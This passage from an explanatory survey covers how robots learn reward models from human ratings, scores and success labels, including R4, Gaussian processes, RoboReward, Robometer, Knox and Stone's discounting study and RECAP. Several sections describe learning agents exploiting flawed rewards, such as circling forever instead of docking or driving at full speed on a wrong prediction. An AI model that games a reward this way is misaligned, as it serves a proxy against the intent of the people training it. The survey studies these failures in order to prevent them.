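The constant $k$ is lower for a less consistent scorer. The loss for one clip is $-\log Q_c$, where $c$ is the grade the scorer gave.

With three grades, boundaries at 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and $k = 30$, a clip with a rescaled return of 0.5 has an 11% chance of "bad", 87% of "neutral" and 2% of "good". The loss is 0.14 if the person said "neutral" and 3.7 if they said "good", in which case training will raise the clip's predicted return.

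The program sets the boundaries according to how often the scorer gives each rating. If a person rates six clips "bad", three "neutral" and one "good", the program sorts the ten predicted returns from lowest to highest and puts the first boundary halfway between the sixth and the seventh. It repeats this as the predictions change. A strict scorer therefore gets a wide range for "bad" without anyone measuring the strictness.

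Setting the boundaries in advance is riskier. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) set them by dividing an assumed maximum return into equal shares. In simulated running with simulated ratings, the loss worked best with an assumed maximum of 25 for two grades and 20 for six. A designer with a new robot would have to find this maximum by trial and error.

Adjustable boundaries can fail early in training, when most clips are bad. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, found that many of the small training batches then contained only one grade, so the program could not place the boundaries sensibly and the reward model predicted the most common grade for nearly everything. To correct this, they made sure that every batch contained all the grades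 and gave the rarer grades more weight.

They also replaced the logarithm with the absolute difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual grade. This limits the effect of a wrong label, because the absolute difference summed over the grades can't exceed 2, while the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. The labels in their experiments came from a vision-language model, a large neural network that works with both images and text, but people also make labelling mistakes, and they rate many early clips as bad.

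#### R4

Kharyal and colleagues object that White and colleagues' loss pulls every clip in a grade towards the middle of its range, although some "good" crossings are better than others. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the grades. It repeatedly picks one clip from each of the $n$ grades, ranks the clips by predicted return from 0 upwards, and compares each clip's rank $\hat R$ with its grade $c$:

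$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose three crossings graded 0 ("bad"), 1 ("neutral") and 2 ("good") have predicted returns of 3.1, 2.4 and 5.0. Ranked by predicted return, they are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.67$. The loss falls to zero if the bad and neutral crossings swap ranks. An ordinary rank jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no useful gradient for training, which is why R4 uses a smooth approximation.

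Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with zero loss are exactly those that put the graded clips in the right order. The proof assumes that the scorer has one fixed reward function and never makes a mistake, and that the model can represent that function. This guarantee is limited because many wrong reward functions also get the order right. The first two rows in the table above both put episode A ahead of episode B, so R4's loss does not favour either.

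Ranking the clips also doesn't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. When all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the ranking unchanged. White and colleagues' rescaling also removes any such constant. But the constant matters once the robot practises in episodes that end when it docks, because a positive one gives the robot a reason not to finish. R4 includes a small penalty on large predictions, which should keep the constant small but doesn't tie it to the scorer's judgements.

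The results in simulation are strong. Each number in the table is the final return, out of a possible 1,000, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the result of the best of three comparison-based methods for each task.

| Simulated task | R4 | White and colleagues | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Two-legged standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
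| Running (Cheetah) | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 did clearly better than all the other methods on four tasks and about as well as White and colleagues' method on the four-legged robot. The comparison-based methods received as many comparisons as R4 received ratings, which would require a person to watch twice as much behaviour.

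However, R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing clips, so the loss was not the only difference. For two-legged walking, its simulated scorer began with 16 grades, six of them for returns below 60, and switched to 10 grades after the first 40 ratings. A person may not be able to make such fine distinctions between clumsy first attempts.

A separate test on three other tasks isolates the effect of the loss better, because both methods learned from the same fixed set of ratings. R4's average final return was higher in all three, but the difference was statistically significant only in the task of reaching for a target with an arm. R4 learned significantly faster in the other two. In one of those, balancing a double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues moved some of the ratings up or down by one grade. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as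 White and colleagues' method with 10% altered. Their analysis suggests this is because R4 fits the average grade a clip would get when ratings are noisy, so it still ranks clips correctly unless the errors give bad clips a higher average grade than good ones.

#### Combining classification and regression

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* uses both kinds of loss. Its classification part is White and colleagues' loss, $L_{\text{class}}$. For the regression part, $L_{\text{reg}}$, it turns each grade into a target return and penalises the squared error. Two adjustable numbers, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, set how much each part counts:

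$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\sigma_c^2} + \log \sigma_c + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\sigma_r^2} + \log \sigma_r$$

Training lowers the $\sigma$ of whichever part fits the ratings better, which gives that part more weight. The logarithms stop training from making both $\sigma$ values so large that the ratings no longer have any effect.

In six simulated tasks with two to six grades, the combination consistently beat White and colleagues' method. With a suitable number of grades, it also beat a standard algorithm that had the true reward. This second result is less surprising because choosing the best of the five grade counts afterwards favours the combination.

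The regression part again assumes particular distances between grades. Its target for grade $y$ is $\log(1 + \alpha \sum_t y)$, where $\alpha = 0.5$ and the grade is summed over the steps of the clip. For a clip of 50 steps, grades 0, 1 and 4 become 0, 3.3 and 4.6. On the wheeled robot's scale, this would make the gap between hitting something and merely failing to dock more than twice as large as the gap between failing to dock and a perfect crossing. This spacing may suit a cautious owner, but the formula is the same for every owner.

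### Where extrapolation comes from

A reward model's predictions for behaviour unlike any in its training data depend on its features, its mathematical form and how widely the scored episodes vary.

The features determine which situations the reward model treats as similar. If the wheeled robot's features are its coordinates in the room, scores for passing the pillar contain no information about a chair added later. If one feature is the distance to the nearest object, the same scores apply to the chair without new scoring. They also apply to a sleeping dog, which the owner may want the robot to treat differently.

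The reward model's form determines how it extends a trend beyond the scored behaviour. Suppose the scorer gives 4 out of 10 to a crossing at 0.2 metres per second and 7 to one at 0.5. A straight line through these scores rises 1 point per 0.1 metres per second, so it predicts a score of 22 out of 10 at 2 metres per second. A robot trained on this prediction would drive as fast as its motors allowed. Limiting the model's output helps somewhat. In R4's main experiments, the last layer of the reward network keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1, so a wrong trend levels off, but the reward can still go in the wrong direction.

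The model has to extrapolate further when the scored episodes cover a narrower range of behaviour. ReQueST's first reward model wrongly gave high reward to the far corner of its map because every good state in the demonstrations lay in that direction. A single low score for a fast crossing would correct the fitted line, but the robot would have to drive that fast before anyone could score it.

### Models that report their own uncertainty

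A Gaussian process is a model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation. It starts from a default, such as an average score of 5, and assumes that similar episodes get similar scores. For two episodes with features $z$ and $z'$, a common measure of similarity is

$$k(z,z') = \theta_0^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is how far scores typically stray from the default, and $\theta_1$, the length scale, is how far apart two episodes can be before a score for one reveals little about the other. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between all scored episodes, with the variance $\beta$ of the scorer's random errors added along its diagonal. Let $k_*$ list the similarities between a new episode and the scored ones, and measure the scores $h$ from the default. The prediction $\mu$, also measured from the default, and its variance $\sigma^2$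 are

$$\mu = k_*^\top K^{-1} h, \qquad \sigma^2 = \theta_0^2 - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*$$

When an episode is far from every scored one, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so the prediction returns to the default and the standard deviation to $\theta_0$. The table applies this to the two crossings above, with a default of 5, $\theta_0 = 2$, a length scale of 0.2 metres per second and scorer errors with a standard deviation of 1.

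| Speed (metres per second) | Straight line | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 ± 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 6.1 ± 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 5.0 ± 2.0 |

The Gaussian process indicates that nobody has scored anything like driving indoors at 2 metres per second, although it doesn't indicate that driving this fast is dangerous. The program can then ask for a score before the robot learns to do it.

This warning depends on the settings. With a length scale of 2 metres per second, the standard deviation at the highest speed drops from 2.0 to about 1.5 without any new evidence. Programs usually estimate the length scale from the scores, and a handful of scores may be too few to estimate it well. The variance formula also leaves out the values of the scores. If the scorer gives the same crossing a 2 and then a 9, the reported uncertainty rises only if the program refits its settings and increases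 its estimate of the noise in the scores.

More seriously, the model can recognise unfamiliar behaviour only through its features. If speed is the only feature, the model can't distinguish a robot carrying a full cup at 0.5 metres per second from one carrying an empty cup at the same speed, and it is equally confident about both.

When the models in an ensemble make different predictions, that is a warning that the behaviour is unfamiliar. In the ambiguity example, a model with the first row of rewards and a model with the second would make identical predictions for episodes A and B, but for the twenty aimless steps they would predict 0 and 4 respectively.

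Disagreement within an ensemble is only useful if something makes the members differ, such as different random starting weights or different subsets of the scores. If every member used ridge regression on both episodes, they would all predict 2.9 for the wander, and the ensemble would look certain. Likewise, straight lines through the two speed scores would all predict 22. Neural networks vary more, but members with the same features and scores can still make the same mistake. R4 trains three networks but uses only their average as the reward, so how much they disagree doesn't affect the reward.

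Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic. Kharyal and colleagues describe an extra loss term that lowers the predicted reward for states and actions missing from the scored data, though they did not use it in their experiments. The term should discourage the robot from relying on guesses, but it also penalises good behaviour that nobody has scored yet.

### Daniel and colleagues' robot hand

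Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, used a Gaussian process to teach a real robot hand to grasp. The five-fingered hand, mounted on an arm with seven joints, had to pick up a small 350-gram cardboard box containing metal bars. The robot had no camera and no information about the box. The policy chose positions for the hand's 15 joints, and the reward model used only the forces at the fingertips, which the program calculated from the effort in the joints.

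A person scored grasps from −1000 to 1000. The reward model predicted the score of the whole grasp from these forces, without dividing it among steps. This avoids the credit-assignment problem. It works for a grasp because one short movement produces one result, but it would be less useful for a long crossing, where training must identify which part of the movement to change.

The robot tried 15 grasps in each round. The program then looked through all the grasps so far, scored and unscored, and picked the one with the highest probability of beating the best scored grasp. If somebody had already scored that one, the program asked nothing more in that round. Otherwise it asked only if

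$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta}} > c$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, $\sqrt{\beta}$ that of the scorer's errors, and $c$ a threshold. On the real hand, $c$ was 3. If a person's scores typically varied by 50 points, the program would therefore ask about a promising grasp only when its prediction was uncertain by more than 150. The robot repeated the grasp for the person to score, and the program refitted the model and looked for another candidate.

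In simulated reaching, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of scores needed, with a moderate loss of performance, and at 2 the results began to get worse. This makes the threshold of 3 used for the real hand a bold choice, though the tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly. In the same simulation, ending the questions once the best candidate already had a score avoided many of them without changing the final performance.

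Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of 150 grasps each. The person scored 6 grasps in the first trial, 12 in the second and 27 in the third, which together made up 10% of all grasps. By the end of each trial, the hand could lift the box firmly and keep it level.

The third trial needed more scores because a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps. The old grasp stopped working, and the hand had to search for another. New ways of holding the box produced unfamiliar forces, which raised the standard deviation, so the program started requesting scores again. This is good evidence for a rule based on uncertainty, because nobody had designed the system to handle a broken thumb, and a fixed schedule of requests would not have adjusted to it.

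For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a reward for reaching a certain total force across the fingers. The hand learned to lift the box reliably in two trials and in 10 of the last 15 grasps of the third, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The researchers call this reward naive, so the result mainly shows how hard it is to describe a level grasp in terms of forces, even though a person can see at once whether the box is tilted.

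The researchers then tested the hand on a wooden pestle, reusing the reward model from the first trial with its six scores and no new ones. In the single trial they ran, the hand learned to grasp the pestle reliably. The pestle required different joint positions, but a firm grip produced similar fingertip forces, so the old scores still applied. The choice of features made this transfer possible, since a reward model based on joint positions would have had to be trained again from scratch.

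The same choice could cause errors with an egg. The model would have been trained on the forces that suit a box of metal bars, so it would predict a high score, with high confidence, for a grip that breaks the egg.

### General robot reward models

Daniel and colleagues' model used six scores and a few well-chosen features. Two projects from 2026 instead each train one large model on videos from many robots, so that it can judge a new task without scores from the owner. Both start from an existing vision-language model and give it a video and a written instruction as input.

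#### RoboReward

The reward model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) grades a whole episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues chose progress grades after a test on simulated robot arms. Robots trained on learned progress rewards did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, but robots trained on a learned success-or-failure label did much worse.

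Their main difficulty was a shortage of failures. The largest public collection of robot videos consists of successful demonstrations, which all get a 5. The researchers created failures from these by changing a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a poor attempt at putting it on a shelf. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appears to stop halfway. Other models wrote the new instructions and grades and filtered out doubtful ones. A smaller collection, RoboArena, provided real failures with progress scores from people.

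This produced 45,072 training examples. The test set had 2,831 examples with different task descriptions, and a person checked each label. The larger of the two RoboReward models was off by 0.665 grades on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.906. These were the general models available in late 2025, and newer ones may do better. For comparison, always answering 3 would be off by 1.2 grades on average if all five grades were equally common.

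Errors vary widely around the average. The same RoboReward model was off by 0.768 grades on RoboArena's real attempts but by 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot, which is worse than that yardstick.

The artificial failures also helped less on real ones. Removing them from training raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole test, but barely changed it on RoboArena, from 0.806 to 0.797. Much of the test consists of failures made in the same two ways as the training examples, so part of the overall gain may come from recognising such examples.

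Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with the model's grades and compared the result with training on a person's success-or-failure labels.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 attempts. On the drawer task, the gap between RoboReward and the person was two successes, which could easily be chance. On the monkey task, the gap was five. The results are impressive for a model that had seen neither task, but a person was still the better scorer.

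#### Robometer

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used more than a million episodes from 21 types of robot, as well as videos of people, to train a model that predicts progress at every frame. For a successful demonstration, the label is the share of the video that has passed, so the frame halfway through is labelled 50% progress. These labels are easy to produce, but they count a demonstrator's pauses as progress.

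Failed episodes have no progress labels because progress may rise and fall during them. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. It was trained to prefer a success over a failure at the same task, a video of the right task over one of the wrong task, and a normal video over one that partly runs backwards. These comparisons require no additional human work.

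Robometer was tested on 976 new episodes from three institutions, some with robots that were not in its training data. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well a model ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text), and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that about 82% of pairs were in the right order.

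The comparisons account for much of Robometer's advantage. With progress labels alone, $\tau$ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and including the failed episodes raised it to 0.64. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, $\tau$ was still 0.55, so the advantage doesn't come only from having more videos.

The remaining errors affect training. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the arm to repeat the mistake. The arm's success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards, compared with 55% with RoboReward's.

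Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may miss rare or subtle failures and can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the effects are visible. It also works from a limited number of frames, so it may not account for an important event early in a long task. For the wheeled robot, a brief scrape against the pillar could fall between two frames.

Both models judge whether a robot carried out an instruction, but an owner may want to score other things too. The models could probably tell whether the wheeled robot had docked, but their training labels don't cover how much room this owner likes it to leave. Further training on the owner's scores might teach them that. Liang and colleagues adapted Robometer to a new collection of robot failures with a single graphics processor, raising $\tau$ from 0.44 to 0.79. However, that collection had about 11,000 episodes, and a person can score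 only 180 in half an hour.

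## Retraining the robot on the predicted reward

Once the program has fitted a reward model, the robot trains on the rewards that the model predicts. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the rule for calculating rewards stays the same, but here it changes every time the program refits the model to new scores.

### New rewards for old experience

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly. Each entry holds the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suppose the first reward model gave the wheeled robot +0.2 for a step that took it within 5 cm of the pillar, because nobody had scored a close pass yet. After the second round of scoring, the retrained model gives the same step −0.3. If the buffer still contains the +0.2, the robot keeps learning from the mistaken reward as well as the corrected one.

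The method in *PEBBLE* (2021) recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This takes little computation, because the program only has to run the same states and actions through the new model. It also lets one new score change what the robot learns from crossings it made long ago. According to *PEBBLE*, reusing experience this way greatly reduces how much practice and human feedback a robot needs.

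Besides storing rewards, these algorithms usually learn to estimate the return that will follow each action. After a refit, that estimate still reflects the old rewards, so the robot may keep squeezing past the pillar for a while, even though every close pass in the buffer now has a negative reward.

Christiano and colleagues instead chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy using its latest behaviour and then collect new behaviour from the adjusted policy. They expected these methods to work better when the reward changes. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

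### Why one round is not enough

The system that Christiano and colleagues built ran three processes at the same time rather than in separate rounds. One let the agent practise and updated its policy, another sent pairs of clips to a person, and a third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. The agent could therefore keep practising while the person was deciding. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers, robots in eight simulated tasks did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 answers in under an hour.

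Results got worse when the researchers asked every question at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably showed the agent repeatedly missing the ball, so the reward model learned that missing was bad but very little about winning. In this test, a program answered the questions using the game's real score, so human carelessness can't explain the result. The researchers could have caught this problem with a second round of questions.

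In another test, a program scored each clip with its exact total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict these scores by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better in the simulated robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better in the Atari games.

Again, the scores contained no human error. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the rewards in the robot tasks varied too much in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. They had reduced the Atari rewards to little more than plus or minus, so this problem did not arise there. The test is evidence against fitting raw totals with a squared error. It is weaker evidence against using grades on a short scale, or against a method like R4 that uses only the order of the grades.

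### How far ahead to plan

TAMER's robot doesn't plan ahead, although planning would spare the scorer some detailed teaching. Other researchers who trained agents from live human rewards had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, but values below 0.9 are rare when an engineer writes the reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone explained why this short-sightedness had worked.

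Their explanation starts from the same preference for praise that Sophie's trainers showed. Of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a car out of a valley, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of hopeless Tetris agents gave more praise than punishment.

If most steps earn something, a far-sighted agent may do better by never finishing. Suppose that docking brings the wheeled robot 4 points and ends the episode, while driving in circles brings an average of 0.1 points a step. Endless circling is then worth

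$$0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to 1 point, so a robot beside the dock will dock. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it comes to 10 points, and the robot will keep circling. At $\gamma = 1$ the total has no limit, so no reward for docking could be large enough to make the robot stop circling. Knox and Stone call this kind of loop a positive circuit.

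The researchers first tested this with reward models that 19 people had produced while teaching the valley task, known as mountain car. They trained a new agent on each model at each of 15 discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at $\gamma = 1$, and 18 did at 0.99. The agents collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task. However, the people had taught short-sighted agents and might have scored a far-sighted one differently.

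In the next experiment, each person therefore trained an agent that already used the discount factor under test. Online workers taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares to some water, pressing one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker's robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and Knox and Stone analysed the data from 42 workers.

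The robots did worse as the discount factor rose, and the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was highly significant. For 35 of the 42 workers, the reward model contained at least one positive circuit. Some workers with far-sighted robots adapted by punishing more, and one remarked that only the punishment key seemed to have any effect. But half of the workers who gave mostly punishment had still created a positive circuit.

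#### Remedies

One remedy is to have the robot give little weight to future rewards. The other is to let it keep earning rewards after it finishes the task. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment as a continuing task, in which reaching the water took the robot back to the start and later rewards still counted. In the docking example, the robot could keep collecting points after receiving its 4, so circling would no longer be the better choice.

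This worked in an experiment with 107 workers. The robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those trained at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. They had also learned more about the goal itself. When Knox and Stone placed the successfully trained robots on squares away from the best route, 18 of the 19 trained at 0.99 found the water from every such square. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

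This remedy is harder to apply outside a small grid. The program recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, which no program could do for every position of a real robot. When Knox and Stone concentrated the calculation on squares near the robot, the robot typically needed 250 steps instead of 70 to find the water for the first time, even in the continuing version, because high values nearby kept it in places it already knew. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical use at the time, and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

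Giving only punishment would also get rid of positive circuits, since the agent would get the most reward by ending the episode as soon as possible. But if a collision also ends the episode, the quickest way to stop the punishment may be to drive into the pillar. For this reason, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water is. The continuing version still worked better than the episodic one for the robot that could plan over the whole grid.

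Short-sighted learning doesn't work for episode scores that a program has divided among steps, because each step's reward is only a share of the total and the robot has to look ahead to the end of the crossing. A practical solution is to give every episode the same length, say 100 steps, and to keep counting after the robot docks. If a step in the dock earns at least as much as a step of circling, docking early always gives the higher total. Knox and Stone mentioned a similar idea, rewarding the agent for having finished, but did not test it directly.

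A score at the end of a task can also help when a person does part of the steering. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a network to estimate the value of each action from the robot's observations and the person's command. The program discards low-value actions and carries out the remaining action closest to the command. The reward can combine hand-written terms with a signal from the person about whether the task succeeded. In the main study, 12 people played a video game about landing a spacecraft, and in a small trial, four people flew a real quadrotor. This design leaves the person in control most of the time, so it is better suited to a robot that assists someone than to one that works alone.

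### How hard to optimise

The longer the robot trains on one version of the reward model, the better it gets at raising the predicted reward, and the further its behaviour may move from anything a person has scored. If it trains too briefly, the scorer sees almost the same crossings again.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports one of the few direct measurements of this trade-off. Sixteen two-armed robots shared a policy for packing a phone into its box, and people labelled each attempt as a success or failure. A central computer kept training the policy and sent the robots updates at fixed intervals.

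| Training steps between updates | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

Each rate comes from 120 attempts, so the difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance. The robots also learned by copying successful attempts, which is gentler than maximising a predicted reward. The best interval for the wheeled robot could be quite different, but a moderate interval is a sensible first guess.

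Designers can also slow the robot down within a round. One brake keeps the new policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that collected the data. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) - \eta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D$ measures how much the two policies differ and $\eta$ sets how much that matters. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy is

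$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\eta}$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the predicted advantage of the action under the reference policy. Suppose that the wheeled robot squeezes past the pillar 90% of the time and swings wide 10% of the time, and that the predicted advantage of swinging wide is 2 points higher. With $\eta = 5$, it will swing wide 14% of the time after training. With $\eta = 1$ this becomes 45%, and with $\eta = 0.5$ it becomes 86%.

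The penalty for departing from the reference policy works best on behaviour that the policy almost never shows. Suppose the reference policy drives at full speed once in a million steps, and the reward model wrongly rates this 10 points above normal driving. With a penalty weight of $\eta = 1$, the retrained robot will drive at full speed about 2% of the time. With $\eta = 0.5$, it will do so almost always. A penalty that seems strong enough for ordinary choices can therefore fail when a single prediction is very wrong. The penalty also discourages good behaviour that the robot has not tried yet.

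Limiting the size of each update has a similar drawback. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with an algorithm that does this, and found that the agent can explore too little when the reward is changing. To compensate, they adjusted a bonus for less predictable behaviour, the only setting they changed from its usual value.

The other brake subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If $\bar r$ is the average prediction of an ensemble and $\sigma$ is the spread of its members' predictions, the robot practises on

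$$\tilde r = \bar r - \kappa\,\sigma$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the best familiar crossing has a predicted score of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has the default score of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Without the penalty, the robot would choose the unfamiliar crossing. With $\kappa = 1$, the penalised scores are 4.0 and 3.0, so it chooses the familiar one.

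When the reward model is uncertain about a behaviour, the system should ask people to judge that behaviour, and the robot should practise it less. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within their ensemble of reward models only to choose queries. They rewarded the agent with the ensemble's average prediction, without a penalty for disagreement.

The two penalties protect against different mistakes. After thousands of unscored practice runs, a robot may often do something that nobody has judged. A penalty for leaving the current policy won't discourage that behaviour, because it is already part of that policy, but a penalty for uncertainty may. If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, $\sigma$ stays small and only the penalty for leaving the policy helps. Using both seems wise, but the scorer still needs to see the robot's new behaviour.

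### Large robot models: π∗0.6

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. At the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained such a model to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Their method, RECAP, relies on a very simple score. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and the program turns the label into rewards:

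$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

With a large enough $C_{\text{fail}}$, any failure is worse than a slow success. In a successful attempt, the return from any moment is minus the number of steps left, so the label also rewards speed.

A second network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. For each task, the program rescales the returns to lie between −1 and 0 and divides that range into 201 bins. The network then predicts a probability for each bin. If the longest attempt lasts 200 seconds and the bins are evenly spaced, neighbouring bins are one second apart. Unlike a single average, the probabilities can distinguish a shirt that is certain to take another minute from one that the robot will either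 finish quickly or ruin.

The program then works out whether each action went better than expected. Over the next $N$ steps, the advantage is

$$A_t = \big(r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}\big) + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the predicted return from what the robot observes at time $t$. Counting in seconds, suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds. If it predicts 50 seconds after the next five, the advantage is $-5 - 50 + 60 = +5$. If it predicts 58, the advantage is −3, perhaps because the robot has fumbled a sleeve.

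If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for that action. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with its label. When the robot works, the input includes "Advantage: positive", which steers the policy towards the kind of action that went better than expected.

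Here the policy learns from actions that a robot or a person really performed, whereas a robot practising against a reward model searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. This limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the predictions, but it also means the policy explores little, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. They consider limited exploration reasonable when the robot can already do the task fairly well.

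In each round, the robot attempts the task using its current policy, people label the attempts, and the value function and policy are retrained on all the data for the task. Both restart from the same pre-trained versions, because continuing from the previous round's versions could make them drift. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which uses RECAP for a desktop robot, also retrains the policy from the same earlier checkpoint in every round.

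During some attempts, an expert watches and can take over the controls. The program labels everything the expert does as positive, whatever the value function predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) keeps this rule for humanoid robots in shops. The rule makes sense if the expert always corrects well, but Amin and colleagues point out that even experts are inconsistent and that takeovers do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

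Adding data from the robot's own work more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry. The failure rate on these tasks fell by about half. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items to fold. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption.

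How the value function was used also mattered. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same data with two standard methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which largely ignores poor actions, produced a much slower robot. PPO needed a very tight limit on each update to remain stable, and with that limit it performed poorly.

Descriptions of RECAP differ on who scores the episodes and what happens to the failures. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a vision-language model labels the episodes and the program discards the failures. Amin and colleagues describe neither step. They list their reliance on human labelling as a limitation, and their policy trains on bad actions as well as good ones.

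### Scores or corrections

The largest improvements in *π∗0.6* came from labels and corrections together, so they don't show how much the labels contributed. Two smaller tests used no corrections. In one, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Successes per hour rose by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robots faster.

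The other test tried to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down, which it often did. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The owner of the wheeled robot has a similar goal, to change how it does a task it can already do, but 1,200 attempts is far more than most owners would want to label.

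*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested the two kinds of feedback one after the other on five tasks, including folding clothes and assembling a stool. Policies that had only copied demonstrations succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Corrections raised this to 81.0%. Success and failure labels, without new corrections, then raised it to 97.3%.

By this count, labels accounted for 16.3 of the 61 percentage points gained, or a little over a quarter. They look more important when measured by failures, since they removed 86% of those that remained. The order probably matters too, because the method learns by copying successes, and a policy that fails two times out of three produces few of them.

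The results also depended on the learning method and the number of robots. The program used each failure to find similar moments in successful attempts, and trained the policy on those moments more often. With 16 robots, this led to the 86.7% success rate on phone packing in the table above. Copying all the successes equally lowered the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%. With eight robots, even the full method left the policy worse than it started on two of the tasks. With 96 robots, it reached 98.3% on phone packing.

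The same fleet's version of RECAP scored 75.0% on phone packing, slightly below its starting point. This is a limited test of the method because that version had only one round of training, whereas Amin and colleagues repeated the process on some tasks.

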